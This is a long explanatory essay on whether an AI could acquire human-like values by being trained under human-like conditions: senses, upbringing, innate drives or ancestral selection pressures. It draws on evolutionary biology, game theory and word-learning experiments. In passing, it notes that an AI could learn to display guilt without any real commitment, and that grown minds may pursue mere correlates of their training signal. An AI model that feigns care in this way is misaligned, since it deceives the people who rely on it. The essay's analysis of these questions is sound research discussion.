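# Could an AI be aligned by training it in the conditions that shaped human values?

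## What is the proposal, and what exactly would be matched?

Aligning an AI means getting it to want and do what its makers or humanity intend. Most proposals for doing this concern the AI itself, including which goals to give it, how to check them, and how to keep them from drifting. A less common proposal is to have the AI learn in conditions similar to those in which humans usually come to care about each other. Humans have particular kinds of bodies and senses, grow up in a family and a group, and start life with certain likes and dislikes shaped by a long history of natural selection. An AI that learned under similar conditions might acquire similar values, leaving its makers less to correct. The usual objection is that an AI has a different structure and learns differently, so the same conditions might produce quite different wants.

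The proposal may not be an alignment method in the strict sense. In *Ant-aligned humans*, Conitzer uses "alignment" only for interventions that direct an AI to act favourably towards people when it would not do so by default, and excludes projects such as emulating human brains. Someone who trains an AI in the conditions of human life hopes to change the default, so that fewer interventions are needed.

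### How a network learns, and how people came by their values

An artificial neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which together turn an input into an output. Before training, the weights are more or less random. During training, a formula called the loss function gives each output a score, the loss, that measures how bad it was. A procedure called gradient descent then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is a small number that scales the step. After many repetitions the network does its task well, without anyone having written goals into it by hand.

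In reinforcement learning, training changes a system so that it obtains more of a numerical reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns reward to situations, such as one point for winning a game or minus ten for a crash. A commenter on *AGI will have learnt utility functions* describes reward as a signal that pushes the system's cognition in one direction or another during training, which is more careful than calling it the thing the system wants. The commenter also distinguishes reward from "value" in the technical sense, which is a forecast of future reward. Here, "values" has its everyday meaning of what a person or a system cares about, which differs from both reward and technical value.

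Still, such a system would care about nothing without reward. Steven Byrnes, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. If its programmers set the reward to zero in every situation, it would emit random outputs forever and never develop a concern for justice.

A learning system's architecture consists of its parts, their connections and its learning rule, as they are before it starts learning. Its training environment is everything it receives and acts on while it learns, including other agents, tasks and the consequences of its own actions.

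Two processes shaped human values, at very different speeds. Evolutionary search is the slow process that selects genomes, and through them brains and drives, by reproductive success. Lifetime learning is the fast process by which one brain changes with experience (the term also covers one network in training). *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes how the two interact in non-human species. Each generation learns during its lifetime, but what it learned is lost when it dies, and only a shift in genomic traits passes to the next generation. Human parents and groups also teach the young some of what earlier generations found out, but a newborn still starts with little more than a genome.

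So evolutionary search could shape people's values only indirectly, by building innate drives. These are signals that make some things pleasant or unpleasant without any teaching, such as pain, hunger and the pleasure of company. The social drives are those that concern other people, including whatever underlies compassion, pride and shame. In humans, the innate drives serve as the reward function. Byrnes locates them around the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep in the brain, and argues that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes from them directly or indirectly. Adult values develop from these drives through lifetime learning. An infant who finds milk and a familiar face pleasant may, forty years later, campaign to keep the village school open.

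Selection shaped these drives in the ancestral environment, the conditions under which human traits arose. Biologists call it the environment of evolutionary adaptedness. People no longer live in it. As a reader notes in a summary under Pope's *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, that environment had no ice cream, so selection could not have acted against a taste for it. The move from that environment to the modern one is an example of distribution shift, a change between the situations a system learned in and those it later meets.

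Researchers disagree about how cleanly the work divides between the two processes. Byrnes holds that the cortex, the large outer sheet of the brain that handles perception, language and planning, learns more or less everything from scratch. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly takes a similar view. Byrnes lists most evolutionary psychologists as opponents, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the cortex starts with specialised modules. He also lists people who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", as though each infant's cortex had been trained before birth. The dispute affects how much developers would have to reproduce to copy the human case. If Byrnes is right, the inherited traits that bear on values are a general-purpose learner and a list of drives, and developers could at least hope to reproduce the list. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, a network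 with the correct drives and a perfect childhood would still lack much of what a human infant has from the start.

### The exchange on LessWrong

The plainest statement of the proposal is in *alephwyr's shortform*, by a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI. Alephwyr suggests that alignment might result from structures outside the system, and might depend on the environment in a very broad sense, not only on incentives. Alephwyr complains that people who think about alignment instead look for the right intrinsic properties in a system, such as the right weights, objectives or utility function (a scoring of outcomes that an agent tries to increase), and then want to make these robust against damage and attack.

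The sun is alephwyr's example. Everyone has seen this warm, bright thing that comes and goes reliably and makes life possible, so the average person can follow a metaphor about the sun from a foreign culture more easily than a page of linear algebra from their own. Many explanations start from this shared experience. The structure of the brain doesn't guarantee such a starting point, and people born on a planet with two suns might communicate and think somewhat worse without it. From this, alephwyr concludes that "alignment needs might be greatly reduced" if the AI simply had sense organs that gave it raw signals equivalent to the human ones.

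The example of the sun makes it plausible that creatures with the same senses in the same world will find one another easier to understand. That would be useful, and alephwyr claims it as a benefit, since an AI with human-like experience should be easier to interpret. But it is a large step from shared senses to shared wants, and the example does not quite support it. Two neighbours in a lawsuit over a hedge have the same senses and the same stock of metaphors and understand each other perfectly well, but want different things.

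The thread also contains a more abstract argument. If we know that a working "alignment context" exists for humans, meaning surroundings in which they turn out aligned, then we could try to reproduce it. If we do not know this, alephwyr sees little basis for preferring human minds to artificial ones.

A respondent agreed that environment matters and thought everyone else already did too. Nobody programs a utility function into a modern system. Developers train the system, and whatever utility function results will probably be a product of its architecture, its environment, its loss or reward function, irreducible randomness and the way people deploy it. The difficulty is that nobody can predict how these interact. The respondent argued that if you took a tribe of protohumans through exactly the evolutionary pressures our ancestors went through, and guided their cultural evolution to the same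 place, you would get a new batch of "aligned" humans. You cannot do this with an AI, because its architecture and training are different. An AI put through human evolutionary environments might plausibly want totally different things.

A little notation shows what the thought experiment concedes. Write *V* for the values a learner ends up with, and

*V* = *f*(*A*, *R*, *E*, ε),

where *A* is the architecture, *R* the reward function, *E* the training environment and ε chance. The protohumans begin from the same stock as our ancestors and go through the same history, so *A*, *R* and *E* all come out roughly as they did before and only ε differs. To expect human values from them is to expect that chance did not matter much. An AI in a copied environment differs in *A*, and what *f* yields at the human *A* is weak evidence about what it yields at another, unless there is some independent reason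 to think that architecture has little effect. The respondent thinks there is none. alephwyr replied that completely different wants seemed unlikely, given how much living things and individual people diverge already, and that closing most of the distance would be worth doing even so.

### The argument, premise by premise

Neither party set the reasoning out formally. Reconstructed, and widened so that it covers more than the senses, it runs as follows.

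1. A learner's values depend on its architecture, its reward function, its training environment and chance.
2. Developers can match an AI's training environment and reward function to the human ones, at least approximately.
3. The closer the match in these conditions, the closer the resulting values will be to human values.
4. The closer an AI's values are to human values, the less remains for alignment work to correct.

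Hardly anyone rejects premise 1. The respondent on LessWrong accepted it and added deployment to the list of factors, which could count as part of the environment for a system that keeps learning after release. People do disagree about how much each factor matters, and this causes most of the dispute over premise 3.

Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, mainly because of the reward function. Byrnes points out that a future AI built on the brain's principles would have a slot in its source code for a reward function, and its programmers could put anything there. The wrong code would make the AI callously indifferent to human welfare. Byrnes says no one knows what combination of code, training environment and other design choices would make it care whether people live or die. Humans evidently have some such code, but nobody has worked out from the hypothalamus what it is, so developers can't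 match it.

The architecture objection challenges premise 3 by appealing to inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to draw one lesson rather than another from the same experience. Suppose a learner receives a reward each time it shares food with a companion who is watching. One learner might come to want the companion fed, while another might come to want an audience when it shares. The rewards so far fit both lessons, so which one is learned depends only on the learner's makeup. If a network's inductive bias differs from a child's, the network could learn something else from a perfect copy of the child's experience.

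*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* takes the objection further. It argues that minds that people grow, rather than design piece by piece, come to care about an odd assortment of things that happened to correlate with the training signal, not about what their trainers had in mind. Humans are an example, since most of what they care about is at best a correlate of reproductive success. Although human values came out of such a process, an approximate match would do little to reproduce them if the assortment depends on fine details of the learner and its history. In that case, premise 3 is false in the graded form the argument needs.

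The dispute is therefore partly about how fragile the process is. A commenter in *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values* thinks it is not that fragile. On the theory this commenter favours, human values are bargains among many brain circuits with different goals and varying sophistication, and their apparent complexity comes from the bargaining. Such a collection should tolerate some error, whereas a small error in copying a single, enormously complicated utility function might ruin everything. This is a conjecture about brains, though, and it does not yet show which parts of human development a developer could safely leave out.

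Scott Viteri gives another argument for premise 3 in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*. He uses "nurture" to mean the training data and training procedure, and "nature" to mean transistors, gradient descent and transformers (the architecture behind today's language models). He grants that current language models are pretty alien when trained only to predict text, that computers already outrun brains on many tasks, and that neurons have to learn in a more decentralised way than artificial networks do. But he argues that few kinds of mind work well, so capable minds will tend to resemble each other, which he calls a functionality selection effect. For instance, image-recognition networks tend to develop the same internal curve detectors once they are accurate enough. He expects values to converge too, because they are built out of concepts. He even expects that octopuses would have reasonably human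 values by the time they invented transformers, because a civilisation has to learn to cooperate on a huge scale before it can build computer chips.

This evidence falls short of the thesis, because curve detectors are concepts, and two agents can share every concept and still disagree about what to do. Viteri acknowledges this gap and admits that one could imagine a civilisation devoted to paperclips with excellent internal coordination, but he leaves the full reply for another occasion. He also does not expect the selection effect to happen in time, because silicon is so fast that an AI could become smart before it became wise, and destroy people well before it needed to cooperate.

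Another commenter in the alephwyr thread objected to premise 4, saying that talk of a working alignment context for humans treats two problems as one: getting people of similar ability to follow common rules, and getting a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to serve people much weaker than itself. Human values might be good enough for the first but not the second. alephwyr answered that humans are not equals either, that they are very elitist about ability, and that the way the gifted treat the less gifted is perhaps the only evidence available about how a superior mind would behave. The examples of good treatment included Einstein, who took trouble to remain accessible to the public, and John von Neumann, who talked to a colleague's child as an equal. The contrary example was the philosopher Nick Land, whom alephwyr describes as praying for the brutal death of inferior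 minds. This answer weakens premise 4 as well as defending it, since it makes contempt for the weak as human as courtesy towards them.

### Four versions

People who argue about the proposal do not always mean the same thing by "similar conditions". alephwyr was talking about senses and received a reply about evolutionary pressures. Viteri imagines an AI that has a loving mother and family and must learn to play well with its peers, then find a place in a wider society. Byrnes focuses on the reward function. These versions of the proposal copy different parts of the human case, so an argument for one may not support the others.

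| Version | What developers would copy | Which process it copies | What it leaves unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | Raw signals like those from eyes, ears and skin | Lifetime learning, but only its inputs | Drives, companions, architecture |
| Upbringing | Parents, peers and a wider society | Lifetime learning, on the side of experience | The drives that make a child respond to parents and peers; architecture |
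| Innate drives | The human reward function, social drives included | Lifetime learning, on the side of reward; it borrows the product of evolutionary search without repeating the search | The experience on which the drives act; architecture |
| Selection pressures | The ancestral environment, with reproduction and death in it | Evolutionary search | The original starting stock, historical accident, and human culture unless developers add it |

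The versions depend on one another. Praise matters to a child because it feels good, but an AI without social drives would treat praise from a devoted simulated mother as mere information. A drive towards company also does little for a learner that never meets anyone. Developers could combine versions, for example in a simbox, Jacob Cannell's name for a closed simulated world where agents are raised and tested for altruism.

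*Making alignment a law of the universe* makes a related proposal that is easy to confuse with all four. It also focuses on the AI's environment, but it proposes altering the laws of that environment so that being nice to humans is useful and scheming is not. For a language model, this mostly means changing the dominant patterns in its training data. The plan does not try to match the human environment, and a world in which kindness was always useful would be rather unlike the one in which humans evolved.

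Suppose that developers build a detailed simulation of a savanna, with predators, seasons and companions, and use gradient descent to train a neural network that controls a simulated body there. This would resemble the ancestral environment but would not reproduce evolutionary search. In breeding and natural selection, helpful mutations take generations to appear, whereas gradient descent, as *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* notes, adjusts each weight over each training example. Evolution could also shape human minds only indirectly, through the genes that set up the learning process, whereas machine-learning researchers, according to a summary of *My objections*, train the whole system directly. Unlike our ancestors, the network can also keep what it learned when its simulated body dies.

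The network does not go through a human childhood on the savanna either. A child is born with drives, while the network has only the reward function that its developers write, and the savanna does not supply one. If they reward the network for surviving offspring, they are using the criterion by which selection sorted genomes in place of innate drives, although no person's brain has ever rewarded them in proportion to their number of grandchildren. If they reward food, warmth and company instead, they are attempting the innate-drives version, and must decide what to write in the slot that Byrnes describes.

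## Which ancestral conditions led humans to care about one another?

To copy the conditions behind human values, a developer would first have to know which ones mattered. In an early answer, Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* proposed that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and offspring, would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect came close to the human level. In his account, such an animal enjoys company and feels some sympathy for its companions. It can also remember times when hunger or anger overrode a social instinct. The hunger or anger has passed, but the social instinct remains unsatisfied, so the animal feels something like regret. Language later lets the community express its wishes, and habit strengthens obedience to them.

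Darwin expected consciences to differ in content. If people were reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely aspire to something milder. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had practised female infanticide.

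Darwin was talking about instincts here, although the word "reared" suggests upbringing. When the writer Frances Power Cobbe objected that his theory reversed the principles of social duty, he answered that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community. A human baby raised in a hive would still have human instincts. So the example supports the idea that selection pressures shape values, but it also suggests that sociability and intelligence do little to determine what those values are.

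### Relatives

Natural selection seems at first to work against caring about others. An animal that gives away food has less for its own young, so the tendency to give should become rarer with each generation. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton pointed out that relatives share genes, so a gene that makes its carrier help a relative can spread through the relative's offspring. Biologists call this kin selection. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours helping when

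*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both in terms of reproductive success, and *r* is their genetic relatedness. Suppose that helping costs one offspring and gives the recipient three more, so *c* = 1 and *b* = 3. For a full sibling, *r* = 0.5 and *rb* = 1.5, so help pays. For a cousin, *r* = 0.125 and *rb* = 0.375, so it does not. The benefit to a cousin would have to exceed eight offspring.

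Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated robots. The robots foraged in groups of eight, each controlled by a neural network whose 33 connection strengths came from its genome. One output of the network determined whether the robot kept the reward for the food it delivered or gave it to the other seven. The researchers used cloning to set the relatedness within groups (*r*) and varied the ratio of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*). Over 500 generations, sharing became common whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare whenever *r* was smaller. When the two were equal, the level of sharing drifted.

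So evolutionary search can produce altruistic behaviour in a very simple artificial network. But these robots could not recognise relatives or remember past encounters, and an output that gives food away is very different from concern about whether anyone else eats.

Evidence from wild animals is harder to get, because biologists can rarely measure costs and benefits in offspring. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that helping to feed other birds' chicks lowers a bird's survival, and noted that hardly anyone had tested the rule in vertebrates that breed this way. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* objects that many field studies do not test the rule, because they start from an existing behaviour and check whether estimated values satisfy the inequality. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, a very general form of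 the rule covers all natural selection, including cases where *r* = 0. It is then debatable what the rule explains. Still, these criticisms give little reason to doubt that relatedness matters.

Suppose that relatives live close together and their offspring compete for the same few places. If I help one neighbour to have more offspring, they displace the offspring of my other neighbours, who are also my relatives. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, explain that when competition is as local as cooperation, this cancellation effect prevents altruism from evolving, no matter how much the help benefits the recipient or how little the helper gives up. A developer who filled a simulated world with families would therefore also have to make the agents compete mostly with agents less closely related to them than those they could help.

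Kin selection also leaves much of human behaviour unexplained. People care about friends and strangers as well as relatives. Akdeniz and van Veelen also point out that relatedness within hunter-gatherer groups is similar to that among chimpanzees or gorillas, so an environment that reproduced only the relatedness of human groups would match those of the apes too.

### Repeated meetings

Reciprocity can make helping a non-relative worthwhile. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single meeting, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does.

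Now suppose that after every meeting there is a probability δ that the players meet again, and that each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect a total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later meeting, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or

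δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At exactly 0.5, both courses yield 6. At 0.8, cooperation yields 15 and defection only 9.

Whether reciprocity evolves depends on how likely two people are to have another similar opportunity to help or betray each other, not simply on how often they see each other. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that major opportunities may come up very rarely, even between neighbours, so the chance of repetition could be too low for reciprocity to evolve in the cases that matter most.

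The calculation also assumes that retaliation makes a defector worse off. The 1 in the denominator is what a defector receives once the other player has stopped cooperating. If one player is strong enough to get 2.5 instead, the threshold for that player rises to 2/2.5 = 0.8. A player who gets 3 or more loses nothing by defecting, however likely the two are to meet again. Reciprocity therefore requires rough equality of power, or at least that each side can make the other worse off, so it gives little reason to expect restraint from an agent that nobody can punish.

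Even among equals, the calculation shows only that cooperation can last when both players already practise it, and permanent defection is also stable. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) let strategies evolve in a game where players choose how much to give and the recipient gets double that amount. Reciprocity supported generous giving when they allowed only very simple strategies. When they also allowed what they call ambiguous reciprocity, in which a player answers small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones, generosity sometimes appeared but never lasted. Raising the number of meetings from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped.

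People also cooperate with strangers they will never meet again. One common explanation is that our ancestors lived in small groups where most encounters repeated. Anyone who mistook a lasting relationship for a single encounter could ruin their reputation, whereas cooperating needlessly did little harm, so selection favoured cooperation. Akdeniz and van Veelen find this unconvincing because an individual could defect at the first meeting and start cooperating only if there was a second, and because participants in experiments distinguish quite accurately between high and low chances of repetition.

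### Reputation and the choice of partners

People who help others sometimes receive help from third parties in return. *Sexual Selection of Human Cooperative Behaviour* reports that among the Ache of Paraguay, hunters who share more also receive more food in hard times. But reputation sustains cooperation poorly in models that assign partners at random, because someone who refuses to help an uncooperative partner looks uncooperative too. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) let individuals in a model choose whom to help, and cooperation rose almost to its maximum.

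*Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* (Claessens and Kyritsis, 2022) used surveys covering 27 and 32 countries and found little support for its prediction that people would be more prosocial where they could easily leave old relationships and form new ones. With controls for shared causes such as harsh environments, only altruism and trust in people of another religion increased with the freedom to choose partners. Differences between modern countries are weak evidence about how a tendency first evolved, but the result makes partner choice look less powerful than it does in the models.

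A deeper problem is that reputation rewards the appearance of caring. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* describes a "calculated Machiavellian strategy", in which someone wants only material benefits and helps whenever they expect to gain more from a better reputation than they lose by helping. Such a person would be hard to tell from a kind one if enough people were watching.

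The economist Robert Frank proposed a reason why real moral feelings might do better, and Akdeniz and van Veelen develop it. Suppose you can hand money to a partner who will double it and may then keep everything. You would not give it to someone who calculates, but you might give it to someone who would feel too guilty to cheat you. Guilt costs that person money after the deal but makes the deal possible. Because this kind of commitment changes how others behave, it can evolve even between unrelated people who meet only once, provided others can tell who has it. The theory also predicts unpleasant traits, because a person who will angrily reject an insulting offer, even at a loss, tends to receive better offers.

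A training environment that copies ancestral conditions needs observers who are good at detecting pretence. If an AI could show every outward sign of guilt without sacrificing anything, there would be no pressure for it to develop real guilt.

### Helpless children

Human mothers get far more help than other ape mothers. According to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of childcare after early infancy, on average across many present-day cultures. Under the cooperative breeding hypothesis, sharing this work made our ancestors more inclined to help in general. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* lists conditions in Africa that favoured shared childcare, including cohesive groups with close relatives in them, children who took many resources to raise and were slow to mature, and food that the young could not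 get or process without adults.

In *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) argue that shared care of children came early and made larger brains possible. Larger brains slow a child's development, so without help mothers would have had too few births. Burkart and colleagues also report that, among both primates and birds, species that rely more on helpers to raise their young are more helpful in general.

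The best-known evidence for this link is a comparison of 15 primate species, in which the amount of care by individuals other than the mother best explained how readily animals provided for their group. But *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid* notes that the only cooperative breeders in the sample apart from humans came from a single family of monkeys, so the sample has fewer independent cases than its size suggests. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* argues that the hormones and infant signals that already make parents care for the young could also be enough to explain why helpers do, without supposing a broader kindness.

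If these critics are right, a simulated society with shared childcare might produce agents that respond to infants and ignore everyone else. In either case, the hypothesis is that selection acted on those who gave care, so it does not imply that an AI would become caring because someone had looked after it.

### Rival groups and shared norms

Darwin thought that communities with the most sympathetic members would flourish best and rear the most offspring. The historian Piers Hale describes this appeal to groups as part of Darwin's answer to Alfred Russel Wallace, who had denied that natural selection could account for human morality. Many biologists have since been sceptical, because selfish individuals do better within each group, and people who move between groups soon make the groups alike, leaving little difference for selection to act on.

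Efferson and colleagues found this scepticism largely justified when group competition acted alone. Group competition supported cooperation only if migration was low, the better-resourced group nearly always won, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest. But they found that competition between groups and repeated meetings within them could together sustain high cooperation where neither did so alone. Repeated meetings made generous reciprocity possible, and group competition kept it from collapsing.

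The strategies that evolved under both pressures were generous towards members of the same group and stingy towards outsiders. Efferson and colleagues then had members of two groups in Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, play the game once with a partner from their own group or the other. They found the same pattern. For first movers, the odds of a larger gift were about six times as high when the partner was from their own group. This fits the model well, although one experiment with two groups cannot show which pressures acted on their distant ancestors.

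Culture may strengthen these effects. People conform to local norms, which can make the members of a group much more alike in behaviour than in genes and so make group selection stronger. Akdeniz and van Veelen see an advantage in this theory, called cultural group selection, because it points to something specific to humans. *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization* adds that people can apply norms they learn through repeated cooperation to new partners they know nothing about. Others give culture less weight, and Efferson and colleagues suggest that a distinctive combination of ordinary mechanisms might be enough.

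The boundary between insiders and outsiders is a serious difficulty for anyone hoping to copy these conditions. The best-performing combination in these models produced care only for insiders, and an AI that acquired this kind of care might not count people as part of its group.

### From fitness to drives

All these accounts explain why a tendency to care increased fitness, meaning success in passing on genes, but they don't imply that people care about fitness itself. A mother comforting her baby isn't estimating their genetic relatedness, *r*.

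Selection could not easily have produced an animal that pursued fitness directly, because the feedback comes too late. An animal cannot wait to see how many grandchildren it has with each mate before choosing one, and many insects die before their offspring hatch. It can, however, respond to cues available at the time, such as sweetness, the smell of rotten meat, an infant's cry, or the familiarity of someone it grew up with. Genes that attached pleasure or distress to such cues spread as long as the cues correlated with reproductive success in the ancestral environment. The drives remain in other environments even when they no longer track fitness, as when people adopt children, love dogs or use contraception.

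Much of what people value in human kindness goes beyond anything that would spread their genes. That is good for ethics, but it is a difficulty for the proposal to train an AI in ancestral conditions. Many different drives would have produced similar numbers of offspring on the savanna, so selection for reproductive success does not determine which of them would appear if the process ran again. People might come to enjoy their companions' welfare, or merely to feel uneasy when a companion cries. These two drives would lead to different behavior as soon as someone invented a way to stop the crying without helping.

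The genome also has limited room for instructions. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each carrying two bits because it can be any of four letters. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes, for the entire body. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and if each has a thousand connections, the genome has about one bit for every 14,000 connections. It cannot specify the exact wiring behind an adult's values, let alone list every situation that calls for kindness.

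Innate drives could still be numerous or complex within this limit. A computer program thousands of lines long fits easily into one megabyte, and a short rule for growth can produce a lot of structure. So the limit is compatible with both Byrnes's picture of a general-purpose learner with a set of drives and the specialised modules that many evolutionary psychologists expect.

### How much is known about the ancestral environment?

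Our ancestors lived on African savannas and coasts, and later in most other habitats on Earth. The conditions that shaped parental affection are also much older than those that shaped language. The "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" is therefore a composite of the pressures that shaped each trait, not a single place or time. Bones and stone tools preserve evidence of some of these pressures, but not of promises, grudges or lullabies.

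The theories often depend on facts that are missing. Efferson and colleagues say that little is known about how often people moved between ancestral groups or who moved, and that many such details will probably stay unknown, so they ran their models under a wide range of assumptions. They point out that even a reliable estimate of how often ancient groups fought would not settle the role of group selection, because one would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died.

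Present-day hunter-gatherers provide some evidence about these conditions. But *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* warns that they are modern populations with thousands of years of their own biological and cultural change, not "living fossils". They also differ from one another. Tanaka, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving*, observed 40 young children among the !Xun of Namibia and the Baka of Cameroon. Mothers in the two groups held their children in about the same share of observed intervals, 16 and 17 per cent, but other people held them in 9 per cent of intervals among the !Xun and 15 per cent among the Baka. A developer simulating an ancestral childhood would have no obvious reason to choose one group's pattern over the other's, or to assume that an ancestral group followed either.

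Some people who work on alignment are more optimistic about evolutionary psychology. They propose defining human values as the evolved adaptations that govern which outcomes people prefer. These include desires that helped people and their relatives reproduce, and compromises, such as a sense of fairness, that let unrelated people live together. Under this definition, an AI could study human values scientifically and recognise when an old preference, such as a taste for sugar, has become harmful in new surroundings. The definition also gives firm answers to some questions. For example, it rules out killing everyone, because almost no human moral intuition is compatible with doing so.

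This case does not depend on a complete record of the past, because researchers can study the preferences of living people and use evolutionary theory to explain them. But its defenders accept that evolutionary psychology is immature and that many of its hypotheses are plausible but poorly tested. So far it provides a definition of what to look for and a rough outline of the answer. Developers can't use it to determine which migration rate, family structure or history of warfare would produce the same values again. If the field did one day fully describe human values, developers could try to train an AI on that description and would have less reason to recreate the ancestral conditions.

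## Would human-like senses give an AI human-like values?

Matching the senses requires less of developers than the other versions. They would need cameras, microphones and sensors for touch, heat and balance that produce roughly the signals human nerves carry, but they would not have to program drives or simulate a savanna. They might gain more of the common ground that the sun provides in alephwyr's example.

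Many everyday metaphors draw on the body in the same way. Arguments carry weight, welcomes are warm, prices rise and sad people feel low. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people do much of their abstract thinking through such metaphors. If they are right, a system that had lifted things, felt the night get colder and learned to recognise faces would have much of the experience that human explanations assume. It might also misunderstand instructions less often. Someone who asks a robot to put a sleeping baby down gently doesn't mention how heavy a baby's head is, because people who have held a baby already know.

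The case for giving an AI human-like senses combines three claims that each need their own evidence: similar inputs give a system similar concepts, those concepts make it easier for people to understand, and they make it care about the same things people do.

### Learning words from a child's camera

The experiments that come closest to giving a network a child's inputs use SAYCam, a set of recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 61 hours of recordings from one child, made between the ages of 6 and 25 months. That is about one per cent of the child's waking hours in that period, assuming ten waking hours a day.

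The system had two parts. One turned a video frame into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the other did the same for a transcribed utterance. Training pulled together the vectors of frames and utterances from the same moment and pushed apart those from different moments. For *N* frames with vectors *v*ᵢ and their utterances with vectors *u*ᵢ, half of the loss was

−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ exp(*v*ᵢ·*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ᵢ·*u*ⱼ/τ) ],

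where *v*·*u* is large when two vectors point the same way and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The other half swaps the roles of frames and utterances. Nobody told the network which object a word referred to. It could learn "ball" only because balls tended to be in view when someone said the word.

The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames, one of which showed what the word referred to. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) reports that the network chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on a vast number of captioned images from the internet, scored only 66.7 per cent on the same test. The network did only modestly well on 64 categories from outside the child's recordings.

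Vong and Lake extended the experiment to all three children, using software to transcribe about 500 hours of video. They trained separate networks on each child's recordings and tested them on 41 categories. The best scores for the three children were 51, 49 and 43 per cent, and the lowest came from a child whose parents often talked to each other about things that were not in view. Replacing the simple language part with a small transformer made little difference, and they concluded that the data mattered more than the architecture. This is mildly encouraging for the proposal, but the architectures they compared were closely related and trained in similar ways, and they all differ far more from a brain than from one another.

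A child's sights and sounds contain enough information for a fairly generic network to connect many common nouns with things, but they may not be enough for it to do this well. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) point out that speech in such recordings is sparse and poorly synchronised with the video, so the named object is often missing from the frame or lost among others. Their system therefore has a built-in bias towards objects. It picks out candidate objects, follows them over a short stretch of video and matches the utterance to them instead of to the whole frame. If children also start with a similar bias, giving an AI the same inputs would leave out part of what makes those inputs useful to children.

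A head camera is also a poor substitute for a body. It doesn't record warmth, weight or hunger, and the network can't turn the camera to look at something else. These experiments therefore test only a small part of the sensory proposal.

### Do different inputs lead to the same concepts anyway?

If networks with very different inputs arrived at the same concepts, developers would have little reason to give an AI human-like senses. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data. A representation is the vector into which a network turns an input, and two networks have similar representations if they treat the same inputs as alike. One reason they give for convergence is that the more tasks a network must handle,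 the fewer representations will work for all of them. Among 78 vision models, they found that the more capable ones had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations more like those of vision models, even though they had learned from text alone.

To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, the vision model identifies the ten other pictures it represents most similarly. The language model does the same for the captions. The score for item *i* is the share of neighbours that match:

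*s*ᵢ = |*N*ᵢ(pictures) ∩ *N*ᵢ(captions)| / 10.

Unrelated models would have an average score of about 0.01 across all items, and models with identical representations would score 1. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.135 for one typical pair, which means the two models share between one and two of every ten nearest neighbours on average.

That score may depend on how few pictures there were to choose from. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car is likely to be another vehicle for any model. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. The vision model could now match a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matched its caption with others that named the same make. Pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, still agreed much better. In another test, image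 and text models agreed on the full ordering of similarities only 51 to 58 per cent as well as vision models agreed with one another. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail doesn't fully explain the gap.

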